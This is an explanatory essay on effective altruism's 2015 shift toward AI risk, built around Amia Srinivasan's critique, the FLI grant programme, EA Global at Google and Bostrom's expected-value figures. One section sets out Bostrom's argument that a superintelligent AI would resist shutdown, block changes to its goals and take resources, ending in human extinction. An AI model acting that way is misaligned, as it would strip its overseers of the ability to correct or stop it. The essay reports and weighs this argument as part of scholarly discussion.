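# Effective altruism's turn to AI risk in 2015 and Amia Srinivasan's account of it

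## What Srinivasan's essay says about effective altruism and AI

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. It grew out of a few small organisations in Oxford and New York in the years after 2007, and for most of its first decade outsiders knew it for malaria nets, deworming pills and cash grants to poor households. Amia Srinivasan's *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, published in the *London Review of Books* in September 2015, was one of the first academic critiques to connect the movement with the fear that AI might destroy humanity. The essay reviewed *Doing Good Better*, a popular introduction to effective altruism by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. Srinivasan is also a philosopher, and she became Chichele Professor of Social and Political Theory at Oxford in 2020.

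Few people would now dispute the connection between effective altruism and AI. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation MacAskill co-founded, describes in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* how it moved from global poverty in 2009 to AI as "the key thing to focus on today". MacAskill now works on how to prepare for rapid AI progress. It is harder to judge whether Srinivasan described the movement accurately in 2015, when most of that shift was still to come or, on some accounts, had already happened out of public view.

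### The movement in 2015

Effective altruists use the term "cause areas" for the broad problems that donors or workers may choose to address, such as global poverty, farm animal welfare or AI risk (the risk that very capable AI systems cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction). In an interview with Five Books, MacAskill named three that the community tends to focus on: global health and development, factory farming, and making sure that the very long future goes well. Effective altruists are supposed to choose between cause areas based on evidence and argument, regardless of personal attachment, so in principle the whole movement could leave one for another.

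Two groups with similar ideas started in 2007. In New York, two former hedge-fund employees, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. In Oxford, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed Giving What We Can on a web forum for utilitarians, and launched it formally with MacAskill in 2009. Its members promise to give at least a tenth of their income. Mollie Gleiberman (2023) records in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, a study of the movement's writings, that the early pledge committed this money to fighting poverty in developing countries. Srinivasan reports more than $400 million in pledges by 2015, though these were promises of future donations.

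In 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd set up 80,000 Hours, named for the number of hours in an average career. It surprised people early on by advising graduates to become bankers and give their salaries away. A year later the Centre for Effective Altruism became the legal home of both Oxford groups.

The larger fortune belonged to an American couple, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. They had created a foundation, Good Ventures, to give away most of their money. With GiveWell, they ran the Open Philanthropy Project, which had begun in 2011 as GiveWell Labs and was renamed in 2014. It was meant to consider projects that were too unproven for GiveWell's ordinary recommendations but had a chance of a very large payoff.

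Srinivasan lists all of these, along with Animal Charity Evaluators and The Life You Can Save, which the philosopher Peter Singer founded. No organisation on her list worked mainly on AI. Gleiberman, writing eight years later, counts the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute among the movement's key organisations.

### From malaria nets to long shots

Srinivasan reaches AI through a series of calculations in her review of MacAskill's book about charity. MacAskill compares benefits largely in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs, each equal to a year of life in full health. He then asks what would have happened otherwise. Someone who works for forty years as a doctor in a poor country might save the equivalent of 300 lives, but another doctor would probably have taken the job and saved most of them. A financier who gives $50,000 a year for forty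 years to the Against Malaria Foundation, at MacAskill's estimate of $3,400 per life, can expect to save around 580 people whom nobody else would have saved.

Projects with uncertain results can be compared by their expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. Suppose one gift is certain to save 2 lives, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 10,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The safe gift has an expected value of 2 lives and the risky gift has an expected value of 10. Someone who goes by expected value alone picks the risky gift, even though it will almost certainly save nobody.

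MacAskill applied expected value reasoning to an Oxford student who wondered whether to go into politics. Ambitious graduates of her course had historically had about a one in thirty chance of becoming an MP. He combined that figure with some conservative guesses about the resources an average MP controls, and estimated the expected value of her candidacy at £8 million, enough to justify it. Robert Mark Simpson, reviewing the book in *Moral Renegades* (2016), took this reasoning to justify long shots in general. He argued that if a person has good reason to think that overhauling global capitalism would do immense good, a minuscule chance of success is no reason to give up.

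Srinivasan doubts that a revolutionary would be treated as leniently. To calculate a revolution's expected value, somebody would have to put a value and a probability on an unrecognisably different world. She argues that, in general, the more uncertain the figures, the less the calculation adds to common sense. She then turns to AI.

### Two paragraphs out of twenty-one

Srinivasan's essay discusses AI only briefly. Two of its twenty-one paragraphs deal with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Only one of the two, about 125 words long, mentions AI. The essay's title comes from a question in that paragraph, "why invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt?" Her evidence is Dylan Matthews's report for Vox from a conference at Google in the summer of 2015, and a calculation by the Oxford philosopher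 Nick Bostrom of how many people might live in the future. She doesn't cite any survey of the movement's members or any budget.

Srinivasan argues that effective altruism's method yields little of use when the numbers are speculative. She finds it "more worrying" that people can use the method to tell themselves "exactly what we want to hear". If the future contains enough people, almost any chance of saving them, however small, has a large expected value, so anyone who can tie a favourite project to humanity's survival can rank it above malaria nets. She suggests that in Silicon Valley that project will be computing, since everyone would like to believe that their own work matters enormously.

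This is an argument about motive. Srinivasan does not argue that AI is harmless or that machines will stay weak, and she does not address the reasons people give for thinking otherwise. A motive for believing something is not evidence against it, but it does give outsiders reason to check the calculations, particularly when the results depend so much on who chooses the probabilities.

A member of the movement replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*. The reply is friendly and mentions that Srinivasan had a long discussion with MacAskill before she published, but it disagrees with her on this point. According to the reply, the people around the Centre for Effective Altruism and GiveWell had started with global poverty (or, at GiveWell, with American education as well), and hardly any had a background in computing. They came to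 support AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, after several years of engaging with the arguments.

That answer is reasonable for the staff, but it doesn't cover the three donors Srinivasan names, who all made their fortunes in technology. Still, the claim that the technology industry may kill everyone flatters only those programmers who think they are also the people to prevent it.

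Srinivasan's remarks on revolution make the charge harder to answer. She says effective altruists are reluctant to estimate the value of a reorganised society, yet readily estimate the value of the next several million years. According to the forum reply, most members are unsure whether a new economic system would be much better, and past attempts to design one look bad. Extinction is clearly a loss, so there is a principled reason to treat the two cases differently. The reply also concedes that there may be some bias in the movement's preference for marginal change.

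### Five claims that can be checked

Whatever one thinks of the motive, the passage makes five claims about the movement that evidence can confirm or undermine:

1. Talk of existential risk dominated much of the Effective Altruism Global conference, held over three days at Google's headquarters in Mountain View.
2. Among existential risks, effective altruists worry most about AI.
3. Their favoured remedy is to put more money into AI research.
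4. Peter Thiel of PayPal, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Elon Musk of Tesla are all major funders of research on existential risk.
5. The case for this work rests on multiplying a vast payoff by a tiny probability of securing it.

Srinivasan writes that AI worries effective altruists more than meteors, plague or catastrophic warming do. Her line about malaria nets suggests that it also worries them more than poverty, but she does not say so. She explains "intelligence explosion" as AI taking over the world and destroying humanity. The term normally means a rapid rise in machine intelligence as AI systems improve themselves or their successors, which people fear might lead to such a takeover.

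"AI research" is the loosest of these phrases, because it covers both research that makes AI more capable and research that makes it safer. Someone who fears extinction may want much less of the first and much more of the second. Srinivasan doesn't distinguish the two, and her gloss that "more money needs to be spent on computers" makes sense only if they are the same.

Srinivasan describes Bostrom as the man who popularised the idea of existential risk, and Musk as a funder. She doesn't mention *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on AI, or the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit to which Musk had pledged $10 million for AI safety research in January 2015, though a reader might expect both.

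### A movement fighting poverty

Two paragraphs before she discusses the conference, Srinivasan calls effective altruism "a rather homogenous movement of middle-class white men fighting poverty". Halfway through reading the book, she had set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households in Kenya and Uganda. Her essay describes the movement both as conventional anti-poverty donors and as people preoccupied with a robot apocalypse. Both descriptions could be true if most of the money went to poverty while much of the talk was about AI, but she does not say how large either share was.

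Later critics have disagreed about how the movement's concern with poverty relates to its concern with AI and the far future. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2023) writes that the movement originally focused on poverty and factory farming, and that longtermism, the view that puts the far future first, grew out of it. Gleiberman thinks the movement had both concerns from the beginning, presenting poverty to the public and AI to insiders. She credits Srinivasan as one of the few early critics who noticed the movement's link with the technology industry.

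Gleiberman, who worked from 4,836 online texts, found that Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's institute when he came up with the idea for Giving What We Can in 2007, and that Bostrom helped create its first logo. She also found that in 2012 MacAskill wrote approvingly that new members tended to arrive worried about poverty or animals, and that arguments about existential risk often won them over. This shows that several founders took existential risk seriously well before 2015, which is hard to reconcile with the forum reply's account of people who all began with poverty. The evidence for a plan is weaker, because Gleiberman did no interviews and a group whose members kept changing their minds in the same direction would have produced similar texts. The founders' interests also don't show what ordinary members cared about or where the money went.

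### Catastrophe in *Doing Good Better*

The book Srinivasan reviews, *Doing Good Better*, is mostly about poverty. MacAskill said in 2022, in a remark quoted by Gleiberman, that it was "all about" how best to improve the lives of the extreme poor. He was promoting a new book about future generations at the time, so the contrast suited him, but Srinivasan's account supports his description. She lists the issues "closest to MacAskill's heart" as cost-effective philanthropy, global poverty and career choice. Her paragraph on AI cites nothing from the book, although a suitable quotation would have helped her. Simpson, who also reviewed the book, worries that Silicon Valley's priorities might take over the movement, but the example he takes from the book is the project of "curing" ageing. If the book discusses AI, the discussion did not attract either reviewer's attention.

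MacAskill does discuss catastrophe there, in the form of climate change. A 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Does climate change deserve more attention within EA*, reproduces the passage. He begins with the standard economic estimate that warming of 2 to 4°C will cost about 2 per cent of global GDP, roughly a year's growth, which he finds not all that scary. But he objects that economists have looked only at the likeliest outcomes. He writes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives more than a 5 per cent probability to warming above 6°C and acknowledges a small risk of 10°C or more, which could bring about the collapse of civilisation. An expected-value calculation has to include that possibility, so the true cost of a tonne of carbon could be far above the economists' figure of $32.

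MacAskill also treats climate change as a cause area and considers who already funds what. His *Errata for Doing Good Better* gives sources for two of the book's figures, which put US government spending on climate change at about $8 billion a year and funding for research into geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, at about $11 million a year.

MacAskill's climate passage uses the same form of reasoning that Srinivasan attacks, but with far less extreme numbers. Insurers routinely deal with severe outcomes that have a probability of a few per cent. Bostrom's calculation, as she reports it, involves 10^52 future lives and a reduction in risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. One can accept MacAskill's argument about carbon and still think that multiplying probabilities by stakes stops being useful somewhere between those two cases.

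## The book, the donation and the first grants for AI safety research

Srinivasan reports only one argument for worrying about AI, Bostrom's calculation about future lives. The argument that reached a wide public in 2014 and 2015 was different. Bostrom set it out in *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. The argument is about how a very capable machine would behave, and none of its main steps depends on how many people might live in the future.

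### Why a clever machine might be dangerous

Bostrom starts from the possibility that machines will one day surpass human ability. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. He gives no firm date for human-level machines, which might arrive within years, later this century or not for centuries, and the rest of his argument depends only on their eventual arrival.

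Bostrom thinks a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise, or even see that wiping out humanity is wrong. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper whose two main ideas he carried over into the book, he defends the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could excel at all of these while its only aim was to count grains of sand or calculate the digits of pi. He expects simple goals like these to be easier to build in than human values. He allows that there may be moral truths that would move any fully rational being, but a machine might plan very well and still lack the faculty for grasping them.

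Bostrom's "instrumental convergence" thesis holds that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, so a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could still be dangerous. A machine is more likely to reach its goal if it is still running, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. It is also more likely to succeed if its goal stays the same, which gives it a reason to stop its programmers from changing that goal. Extra computing power and raw materials help with nearly any goal. In one example, a machine built only to settle the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, turns the whole Earth into computing hardware for the calculation, without any hostility towards the people who live there.

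The last step is the intelligence explosion. Bostrom expects superintelligence to follow human-level AI surprisingly quickly, because machines could help design better machines. Engineers usually make a technology safe by fixing faults as they appear, but that works badly if a system quickly overtakes its makers and has reasons to resist being fixed. The makers would have to get its goals right beforehand, which Bostrom calls the control problem.

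The argument has gaps. Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, and a dangerous outcome is likely only if the people who build such machines fail to give them safe goals. *The Superintelligent Will* doesn't establish that they will fail, though Bostrom warns in a footnote that giving a superintelligence goals that respect humans may be hard in practice. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a philosophical commentary on the book, points out that Bostrom's replies to objections to orthogonality rely on the possibility of an AI whose final goals are stable and overwhelming. A machine with weak or shifting goals might never pursue any of them to such extremes. Still, someone who accepts all four steps has reason to fear for people alive now, without any calculation about future people.

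### Endorsements and doubts

The book sold well for a work of philosophy, reaching number 17 on the *New York Times* list of science bestsellers for August 2014. That month Musk made headlines by agreeing with Bostrom that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In March 2015 Bill Gates said he would "highly recommend" the book. Peter Singer and Derek Parfit, two philosophers whom effective altruists read closely, also thought it important.

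Reviewers were more guarded. *The Economist*'s reviewer said Bostrom spent much of the book on "speculations built upon plausible conjecture", but that the subject still deserved hard thought. *The Guardian*'s reviewer recalled that people had once before expected AI to overtake them soon, and had been disappointed in the 1960s. Miles Brundage was warmer in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a review for the journal *Futures*, and called the book seminal. He also complained that people constantly misdescribed the ideas of Bostrom and his famous endorsers. A few weeks after his review was published, Srinivasan made a mild version of this mistake by defining an intelligence explosion as the takeover itself.

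### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark led and Tallinn had helped to found in 2014, brought the question to AI researchers. It held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, with no press and a rule against sharing anyone's remarks without permission. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists one long session each on economics, law, and how and when people might create human-level AI. Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in the remaining session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

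Most of the scientific organisers came from mainstream AI. They included the three founders of DeepMind, Google's research director Peter Norvig, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had written the standard textbook with Norvig. Two effective altruists, Toby Ord of Giving What We Can and Howie Lempel of the Open Philanthropy Project, appear in the group photograph, but neither was listed on the programme.

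An open letter followed. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reported more than 70 signatories on 11 January, including Russell, the DeepMind founders, Stephen Hawking and Musk. By the end of the year, more than 8,600 people had signed. The letter's wording helps explain why so many did. It called for research on how to gain the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", so researchers could sign it even if they thought Bostrom was quite wrong about superintelligence.

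### Musk's pledge and 300 applicants

On 15 January Musk promised the institute $10 million. The announcement, which Siegel (2015) reprinted in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, gave his reason: prominent people in the field were calling for work on safety, and he agreed with them, so he was paying for some of it. Although he publicly appealed to the judgement of experts, the letter can't have been what first persuaded him, because he was already an adviser to the Cambridge centre and had been alarmed since at least the previous summer.

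The Future of Life Institute then invited proposals for a first round of grants totalling about $6 million. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for projects and up to $1.5 million for a research centre on AI policy. Eligible work had to focus on making AI "more robust and/or beneficial" and "not on the standard goal of making AI more capable", a condition that matters a good deal for Srinivasan's claim about AI research. The organisers expected about half the money to go to computer science and the rest to policy, law, ethics, economics and education.

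The Future of Life Institute allowed only a few weeks for first applications. Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that it still received about 300, which requested around $100 million in total, about seventeen times the amount available. Reviewers invited roughly the best quarter to submit full proposals. On 1 July the institute announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million. Kumar (2015) reports in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that it kept the other $4 million of Musk's pledge for whichever areas looked most promising later.

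### Why the Open Philanthropy Project joined in

The total exceeded $6 million because the Open Philanthropy Project added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the combined funds. In March 2015 it had named risks from AI a priority within its work on global catastrophes. It explained the grant that August in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which is unusually frank about what went wrong.

Open Philanthropy's main reason for its grant was that this was the first grant competition to invite mainstream academics to work on AI safety, and good applicants who were rejected might not try again. Lempel read the first proposals with Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and they concluded that $6 million would leave promising ones unfunded. Musk had capped his contribution and required the institute to spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for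 three years. A one-year project could draw only on the first year's money, so every short project the panel chose would leave some of the later money unused. Open Philanthropy's grant removed that problem and paid for all the proposals the panel thought strongest.

The most serious risk it recorded was that the research might be useless, because nobody yet knew which directions would matter. It saw some risk that attention to the field would lead to counterproductive regulation, but expected the grant to reduce that risk on balance. It also thought some winners would probably have found funding elsewhere.

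Other complaints concerned the institute, which relied on volunteers. It judged proposals with Open Philanthropy while also asking it for money, and Open Philanthropy felt that this had affected what the institute told it. There were "significantly fewer very strong proposals" than the institute's early estimate had implied. The institute had also told finalists that small budgets stood a better chance. Some strong teams withdrew, possibly for that reason, and cutting-edge topics such as deep learning ended up somewhat under-represented. In hindsight this was a serious gap, because deep learning is the method behind the AI systems that people now worry about.

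### Was it "more money in AI research"?

According to Srinivasan, effective altruists' "favoured solution is to invest more money in AI research". A sample from the grant list in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) shows what some of the money was for.

| Lead researcher | Grant | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | $1,500,000 | A centre for AI strategy and policy, joint with Cambridge |
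| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | $342,727 | Aligning AI systems with human values |
| Benja Fallenstein, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $250,000 | Keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human interests |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | $227,212 | Learning what people value from how they behave |
| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | $200,000 | Making AI systems explain their decisions |
| Heather Roff, Denver | $136,918 | Human control of autonomous weapons |
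| Michael Webb, Stanford | $76,318 | The economic transition to AI |

According to the project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Evans wanted AI systems to learn human preferences by watching people choose. Existing algorithms assumed that people always act in their own best interests, so a program watching someone put off a tax return would infer that they wanted to file it late. His team planned to build procrastination and impulsiveness into the model. Fallenstein's group took on Bostrom's third step directly, using simplified mathematical models of an agent that would not resist its programmers' attempts to correct its goals.

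Roff's team addressed a more immediate problem. Governments were saying that autonomous weapons must stay under "meaningful human control" but hadn't settled what that meant. The team proposed a definition and a public database of existing semi-autonomous weapons.

"AI research" is a poor description of this list. By a rough count from the titles, about 40 per cent of the money went to policy, law, forecasting, economics, ethics and education, and more than half of that went to Bostrom's centre. The technical projects are AI research in the ordinary sense, but the rules excluded work aimed at making AI more capable. The call permitted only a "modest allowance" for computers and other equipment. Salaries came first on its list of permitted costs.

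Safety and capability research overlapped somewhat, however. One grant went to Fuxin Li at Georgia Tech to teach image-recognition networks to estimate when they were likely to be wrong. The project was also meant to make training them more automatic and less prone to failure, which would help anyone who builds such networks. A year and a half later, Open Philanthropy was more worried that some researchers were describing work they would have done anyway as AI safety. A sceptic could fairly say that part of the money simply subsidised ordinary computer science.

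Srinivasan's claim is better supported if she means only that the movement preferred research to other remedies. The programme's one effective altruist funder chose to pay for studies, and it counted hasty regulation among the risks.

### Musk, Tallinn and Thiel

Srinivasan is right about Musk, one of the three donors she names, although much of his $10 million had been promised but not yet paid when she wrote. The institute spent $2.9 million in total in 2015, and most of the payments to researchers were first instalments.

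Tallinn contributed less money than Musk but did more of the organising. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre, and the institute credits him with paying for the whole Puerto Rico conference. Conferences made up 5 per cent of the institute's spending that year, or about $145,000, so this gift was far smaller than Musk's. It does not include anything he gave to other organisations. Without the conference, Musk might not have made his pledge.

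Thiel is not among the donors the institute thanked for 2015, and neither the conference programme nor the caption to the group photograph lists him. He could well have supported other groups working on existential risk, so this doesn't refute Srinivasan's claim about him, but the records of the year's best-documented AI safety funding don't support it.

### The movement and its allies

The episode was only partly a case of effective altruism spending its money on AI. Most of the money came from Musk, whose link to the movement was that he donated to a cause it shared and spoke at its conference that summer. The Future of Life Institute did not rank charities or recruit people to give away their income, and in 2015 it also organised open letters on autonomous weapons and on the digital economy. Its methods were sometimes similar to the movement's, though. Reviewers were to rate proposals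 by "expected positive impact per dollar" and to weigh the chance of success together with the importance of succeeding, which amounts to expected value reasoning.

The share of the money that went to the movement's own organisations depends on which organisations are counted. The Centre for Effective Altruism received one grant of $119,670, less than 2 per cent of the total. Adding the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's centre, in line with Gleiberman's wider list of key organisations, brings the share to about 29 per cent. Open Philanthropy later counted eight of the 37 grants as going to people or groups within the effective altruism community, and thought these recipients would have been somewhat likely to do similar work without the programme.

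Open Philanthropy disclosed that the people involved also knew one another well. Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition, worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. He was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision to give the money. Beckstead was a research associate at the same institute and a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had submitted two proposals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had also submitted two. Its former director now worked for GiveWell, and its current director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.

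None of this shows that anyone chose a bad project to help a friend. The institute had a panel of outside reviewers, and much of the money went to university computer scientists with no apparent tie to the movement. Srinivasan suspected flattery, but the grant page, published a month before her essay, would have supported a different worry, that a small circle of friends was judging both how important the problem was and who should be paid to work on it. Dewey later joined Open Philanthropy to run its grants on AI risk.

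## The conference at Google and Dylan Matthews's report

The Effective Altruism Global conference ran from 31 July to 2 August 2015 at Google's campus in Mountain View, California, a month after the Future of Life Institute announced its grants. Its main attraction was a panel on superintelligence. Musk, who had paid for most of the grants, sat on the panel with Bostrom and Russell, who had each won one, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose colleagues had won another. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the grant competition, moderated.

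Srinivasan's description of the conference comes from Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox. He left the conference worried that AI was taking over a movement he admired. In 2026 he wrote that he had been wrong about AI, though not about the conference.

### The programme

Jeff Kaufman, one of the speakers, later listed 31 sessions in *EA Global Videos* (2015). Only the superintelligence panel was explicitly about AI. Two others dealt with existential risk in general: Bostrom's talk "Astronomical Stakes" and a panel on how to make a difference to such risks. Global poverty and animal advocacy each got one session with three speakers. Around a dozen sessions were about effective altruism itself, including careers, running a local chapter and dealing with the media. Of the sixteen organisations that gave short updates on their work, three worked mainly on AI or other existential risks.

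By this count existential risk took up about a tenth of the programme, which does not suggest that it dominated. But the count gives a small session the same weight as a panel with Elon Musk, which Matthews called the "most hyped event" of the conference, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015). It also leaves out conversations between sessions, which shaped his impression at least as much.

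Kaufman also made the case at the conference for fighting global poverty. *Why Global Poverty?* (2015), the text of his talk, cites GiveWell's rough estimates of $2,300 to save a life with bed nets and $75 for a year of healthy life through deworming. American regulators would spend about $9 million to prevent one death. Kaufman accepts that few people work on AI risk, which usually means that a newcomer can achieve more, but he objects that nobody would know whether the work was succeeding. Researchers might decide which theorems a safe machine would need, prove them and win the respect of mathematicians, and everything would seem to be going well even if they had picked the wrong theorems. He names existential risk, animal suffering and the growth of the movement as the main rivals to poverty among the people there, a more even picture than Matthews's. The organisers had asked him at short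 notice to replace someone else, and he wrote the talk in the two hours before he gave it.

There were smaller events in Melbourne and Oxford. Tyler Alterman's *New EA Global* (2015) advertised Tallinn and Dan Ariely, the author of *Predictably Irrational*, as speakers at the Oxford one. Kate Grant, who ran the Fistula Foundation, also spoke there, according to the foundation's *CEO Kate Grant Speaks at Oxford University* (2015). MacAskill had used the foundation in *Doing Good Better* as an example of a cause he felt a personal tie to but should not fund, and Srinivasan criticises him for this at some length.

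About fourteen talks in the batch of recordings that includes EA Global's *Hilary Greaves, Peter Singer, David Pearce, & Justin Oakley* (2015) don't match the Mountain View programme and probably come from Melbourne. They cover deworming, animal ethics, Christianity and virtue ethics. One title, "Astronomical stakes", suggests existential risk, but none of the titles mentions AI.

Matthews reported only on the Californian event. He established that AI had the most prominent slot and that several people told him poverty hardly mattered by comparison, but he could not establish how many attendees agreed with them, let alone how many effective altruists elsewhere did. A conference at Google with Musk speaking probably drew more people interested in AI than one in Melbourne.

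Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism made a similar point in a reply that month. They wrote that people focused on AI were "in the minority" and that several of the movement's main organisations worked on poverty. They noted that Jacquelline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving to education, development and renewable energy, had spoken just before the superintelligence panel. They gave no figures for the movement as a whole. Their reply and Matthews's report could both be right, because a minority can dominate a conference, particularly if it includes the most popular speakers.

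### "A rounding error"

Vox published Matthews's article, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), on 10 August. Matthews wrote as a friend of the movement and had sat on the conference's media panel. He credited GiveWell with pushing donors towards evidence and praised effective altruists for taking the suffering of farm animals seriously. But he found the movement very white, very male and full of technology workers, and thought its priorities had begun to follow its members' interests. He wrote that computer science graduates had convinced one another that research in their own subject would do the most to save the world. Several attendees told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

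That phrase comes from a calculation of how many people might ever live. Boing Boing (2015) reproduces a simple version from the article. About 108 billion people have lived so far, and if humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will reach about 3 quadrillion. Everyone who had lived by 2015 would make up 0.0036 per cent of that total.

When Matthews raised doubts, a common answer was that even a tiny chance of reducing the risk would do more good than fighting poverty, because so many future people were at stake. He objected that this reasoning could justify almost anything. Ball (2021), in *My expected value is bigger than yours*, quotes Matthews's example of a wizard who says that humanity will die out unless you give him $10 for a spell. Even if you are almost certain that he is lying, multiplying the small remaining probability by 10^52 future lives means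 that, by Matthews's reckoning, you save 10^32 people for $10. A tiny probability of a vast payoff can therefore outweigh every ordinary consideration in an expected-value calculation, a problem known as Pascal's mugging.

Matthews also complained about charities that exist to promote effective altruism. He wrote that such promotion, taken too far, produces "a movement that's really good at expanding itself" but not necessarily at helping anyone. Around a dozen of the 31 sessions were about the movement itself, so the programme supports this complaint rather better than the one about AI.

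### What Srinivasan took from Matthews

Srinivasan cites Matthews only for what people talked about at the conference, but she probably drew on his report for more than that. She gives Bostrom's figures in the same order as Matthews, with the same two assumptions about interstellar travel and minds on computers. Her suggestion that AI appeals to people in Silicon Valley because it flatters their own work is close to his remark about computer scientists. She also makes much the same objection as Pascal's mugging, without using the name.

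Matthews may also be the source of Srinivasan's least precise phrase, that effective altruists want more money for "AI research". Ryan Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, quotes him as finding it hard to think of ways to tackle the problem "other than doing more AI research", which he worried might itself make a catastrophe more likely. Srinivasan mentions the research but not this worry. Carey answered that people concerned about AI were also briefing politicians, forecasting the technology and trying to speed up safety work relative to the rest of the field. The Future of Life Institute's grant list, then six weeks old, supports his answer.

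### Bostrom's calculation in powers of ten

The numbers come from Bostrom (2012), *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in *Global Policy* in 2013. Bostrom estimates that a civilisation that spread through space and ran human minds on computers could support at least 10^54 years of life, or 10^52 lives of a hundred years each. He then supposes this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and asks what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point.

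| Step | Multiply by | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| Possible future lives | | 10^52 |
| 1 per cent chance that the estimate is right | 10^-2 | 10^50 |
| A billionth (10^-9) of a billionth (10^-9) of a percentage point (10^-2) | 10^-20 | 10^30 |

Bostrom, however, writes that the reduction is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is 10^11 × 10^9, or 10^20 lives. His own inputs give 10^30, which is ten billion times larger. The discrepancy is in the paper itself, and Matthews and Srinivasan both repeat the comparison unchanged. It doesn't weaken Bostrom's conclusion, because the reduction would be worth even more than he says. But neither the critics nor the defenders who quote the figure remark on the error, so perhaps nobody was using it to mean more than "a lot".

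Srinivasan's essay also has two numerical slips, neither of which affects her argument. Online copies have lost a superscript, so they give the future population of the universe as "1052" instead of 10^52. She also writes out a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point with one zero too many, which makes it 10^-19 per cent instead of 10^-18.

The same paper contains a more modest calculation, which she leaves out. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, with no space travel and no minds on computers, there will be about 10^16 lives of normal length. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, is then worth 10^8 lives. Bostrom calls this a hundred times the value of a million lives, and here the arithmetic is correct.

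Bostrom doesn't think the danger itself is tiny either. He reports that people who have studied the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, though he warns that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. The tiny number in his calculation is the amount by which somebody reduces the risk. He chose it to show that even so small a reduction would be worth having, not to estimate what a donation would achieve. Readers of Srinivasan's essay could easily miss this, because she describes the risk as "hypothetical" and the chance of preventing it as extremely remote.

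### Does the case need tiny probabilities?

Carey replied that it doesn't. He cited surveys in which the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI by a date between 2035 and 2050. He argued that someone who is unsure whether such machines would be dangerous has no reason to put the chance at one in a quadrillion, and should start somewhere nearer 50 per cent. He borrowed a comparison from Rob Wiblin, another speaker at the conference. A volunteer on an American presidential campaign has perhaps a 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result, yet nobody dismisses volunteering for combining a low probability with a high payoff.

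A rough calculation supports Carey. At MacAskill's figure of $3,400 per life, Musk's $10 million could have saved about 2,900 people through malaria nets. Counting only the roughly 7 billion people alive in 2015, the money did more good in AI safety if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 1 in 2.4 million. That probability is small, but it falls within Wiblin's range for the campaign volunteer and is about 40 trillion times larger than the reduction in Bostrom's example. Kaufman's objection still applies, because nobody had a way to find out whether the $10 million achieved that much.

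Carey's 50 per cent is a reasonable starting estimate for whether human-level AI is coming, but a poor one for whether a particular donation will prevent a disaster. A commenter on his post asked for evidence that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence, that this would be bad for humanity, and that anyone had a credible chance of changing the outcome. Carey admitted that the last of these was harder. The field had some theoretical results, millions of dollars from "eccentric billionaires", a popular book and meetings with governments, but none of this yet showed how to build a safe machine.

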